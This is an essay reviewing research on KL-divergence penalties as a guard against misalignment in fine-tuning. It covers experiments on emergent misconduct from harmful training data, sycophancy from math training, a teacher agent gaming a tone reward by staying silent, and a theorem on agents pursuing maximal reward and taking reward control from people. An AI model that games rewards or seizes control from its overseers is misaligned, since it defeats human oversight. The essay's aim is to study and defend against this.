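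They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. A language model then judged the trained model's replies to 24 general questions and to questions on the trained subject. A good defence should reduce misconduct on the general questions but still let the model learn from the data, so misconduct in the trained subject counts as success at the task. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The table shows their average results over the four harmful datasets, along with the mathematics scores.

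| λ | Misaligned replies, general questions | Misaligned replies, trained subject | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% | not tested |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% | not tested |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% | 87.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% | 61.3% |

Raising the penalty weight λ from 0.03 to 0.1 cut general misconduct by 84% but also cut learning of the trained subject by 44%. No weight prevented the misconduct while preserving the learning. In mathematics, a weight of 0.1 reduced accuracy by only three points, but at a weight of 1 the model did worse than with no training (66.3%). The best penalised policy cannot earn less reward than the reference, so training at that weight probably failed to find it.

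How much the penalty hurt performance on other harmless tasks depended on how far those tasks departed from the reference model's usual behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task in which the symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign might mean "multiply". Without a penalty, the model got 30% to 38% of these problems right. With λ = 0.1 it got at most 1%, no better than before training. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model scored 44.6% and the unpenalised one 41.6%. The earlier bound on lost reward may explain this difference, since it grows with the best policy's divergence from the reference. If the reference gives high probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, the model has to move far from it to learn a new meaning. The reference may have been less certain of its answers in Faroese.

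Mixing in 5% of selected examples of good conduct was a better defence overall than the penalty. It reduced general misconduct to about 1%, and the model still learned the trained subject as well. But 13% of the model's general replies were incoherent, compared with 1% under the KL penalty. Each result on the harmful datasets comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. The large drop at λ = 0.1 appeared on all four datasets, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

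The penalty's protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misconduct spread after very little further training without it. Judged by disposition retention, the penalised model had kept its good conduct but had not become much more resistant to losing it.

A developer can also apply the penalty only to situations that matter morally. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on harmful medical advice and penalised divergence from the original model only on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. This simple method did better than the more elaborate ones they tested, though a trade-off remained. In a second experiment, mathematical training made a model more likely to agree with users' wrong answers. On problems about greatest common divisors, only examples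 on that same topic prevented this. Like a hand-written prior, the examples mainly cover cases that somebody anticipated.

None of these studies used a reference trained specifically for good character. Kaczér and colleagues used an ordinary assistant model and assumed it was aligned. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) also penalises divergence from a model with existing safety training, because the model's full set of probabilities carries more information than a stock refusal. Such a model may reliably refuse dangerous requests without being especially honest, patient or fair. The experiments suggest that a penalty can preserve behaviour the reference already has, but they don't show whether a reference could give a model a virtue it lacks.

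### When the reference only predicts good people

Even a reference built from the conduct of trustworthy people may not keep an agent trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers have to penalise divergence from a model that predicts what those people would do, rather than from the people themselves. A careful predictor never completely rules out an action just because it has never seen them take it.

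Suppose an honest officer has refused every bribe, and a predictor considers two explanations. The first, with a weight of 0.999, is that the officer always refuses. The second, with a weight of 0.001, is that the officer refuses until the border post gets a new flag and accepts every bribe afterwards. Both fit the past perfectly, so more years of honest records under the old flag would leave the weights unchanged. If an agent starts taking bribes when the new flag goes up, the first bribe adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to its divergence from the predictor. That bribe rules out the first explanation, so the predictor assigns probability 1 to every later bribe, and the total divergence stays at 6.9 nats even after a million bribes.

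The theorem by Cohen and colleagues makes this general. It assumes an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation of the trusted people's conduct and write a variant that is identical until some new event occurs, and then pursues near-maximal reward.
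2. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits, which cover a description of the reward, the event, one further number and a fixed amount of code for the search.
3. The variant therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. As long as the event has never happened, both make the same predictions, so no data can reduce this ratio.
4. After the event, an agent can pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its existence with a total divergence of at most about Δ bits.

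More training data helps only by using up the simple new events, and the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The conclusion is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, because an advanced agent could permanently secure its reward by taking control of it away from people.

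One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, and continued silence added little. Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations 89% of the time.

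When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations and kept the total limit the same, silence became no rarer, and with a limit of 20 nats it became more common. That limit looks strict as an average, at only 0.08 nats per token. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence and not the average.

The theorem calls for caution because no computer can run the ideal predictor, and real networks may not retain such odd explanations. It also proves only that a harmful policy exists within the limit, not that training would find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not test one premise, that near-maximal reward has a short description, since silence was simple for other reasons. But the experiment does show that a small divergence can produce a lasting change in a model's conduct, which is the part of the argument that matters most for λ.

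A hand-written virtue prior largely avoids the problem because it does not learn from the agent's behaviour. Under the 5% prior, an officer who always accepts bribes incurs a penalty of 3.0 nats for each one, or 300 nats for 100 bribes. A language model used as a reference has the officer's earlier bribes in its context, so it predicts more bribes.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible explanation. The remaining probability is the chance that the agent asks a person for help. In the flag example, one explanation rules out accepting and the other rules out refusing, so the agent would have to ask. If the plausible explanations include the one that correctly describes the trusted people, an agent that stays close to this predictor is guaranteed to stay close to those people. Nobody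 yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent that asks too often would be of little use.

### When developers keep or drop the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty toward a predictive model. Papers from 2025 and 2026 are divided on whether to use one. The main reason for dropping it is that many developers now train on problems with checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for training models to reason at length, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because such models have to move far from where they started. This argument is sound for mathematics, where a correct answer is the whole aim, but it doesn't apply to conduct, because checking final answers doesn't show whether the model was honest in reaching them.

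Hardware can also affect whether the penalty is used. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the reference and the model being trained did not both fit in the memory of its two graphics processors. A virtue prior of three numbers would take up almost no memory.

DAPO drops the explicit penalty but still limits how much a single update can change a token's probability. Gao and colleagues note that a similar limit in their algorithm slowed the drift from the starting model. But like a moving reference, such limits do not cap the total distance from that model.

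Other developers keep a weak penalty, as the NVIDIA team did with a weight of 0.0001 and periodic resets. Those who keep a stronger one mostly distrust the reward or fear that the model will lose old skills. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* keeps its penalty to preserve the model's command of language and its output format. Another reason to keep a penalty is that it can stabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard algorithm got worse during training when rewards were rare and the penalty was absent, though that penalty held the model near a recent copy of itself rather than a fixed reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* similarly found that a penalty can steady training on data from older versions of the model.

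All of these reasons concern output quality or training stability. A developer who followed them would drop the penalty once the reward was accurate and training was stable. A virtue prior would be most needed then, because making the task reward accurate does not reduce how much of it a policy can earn dishonestly.
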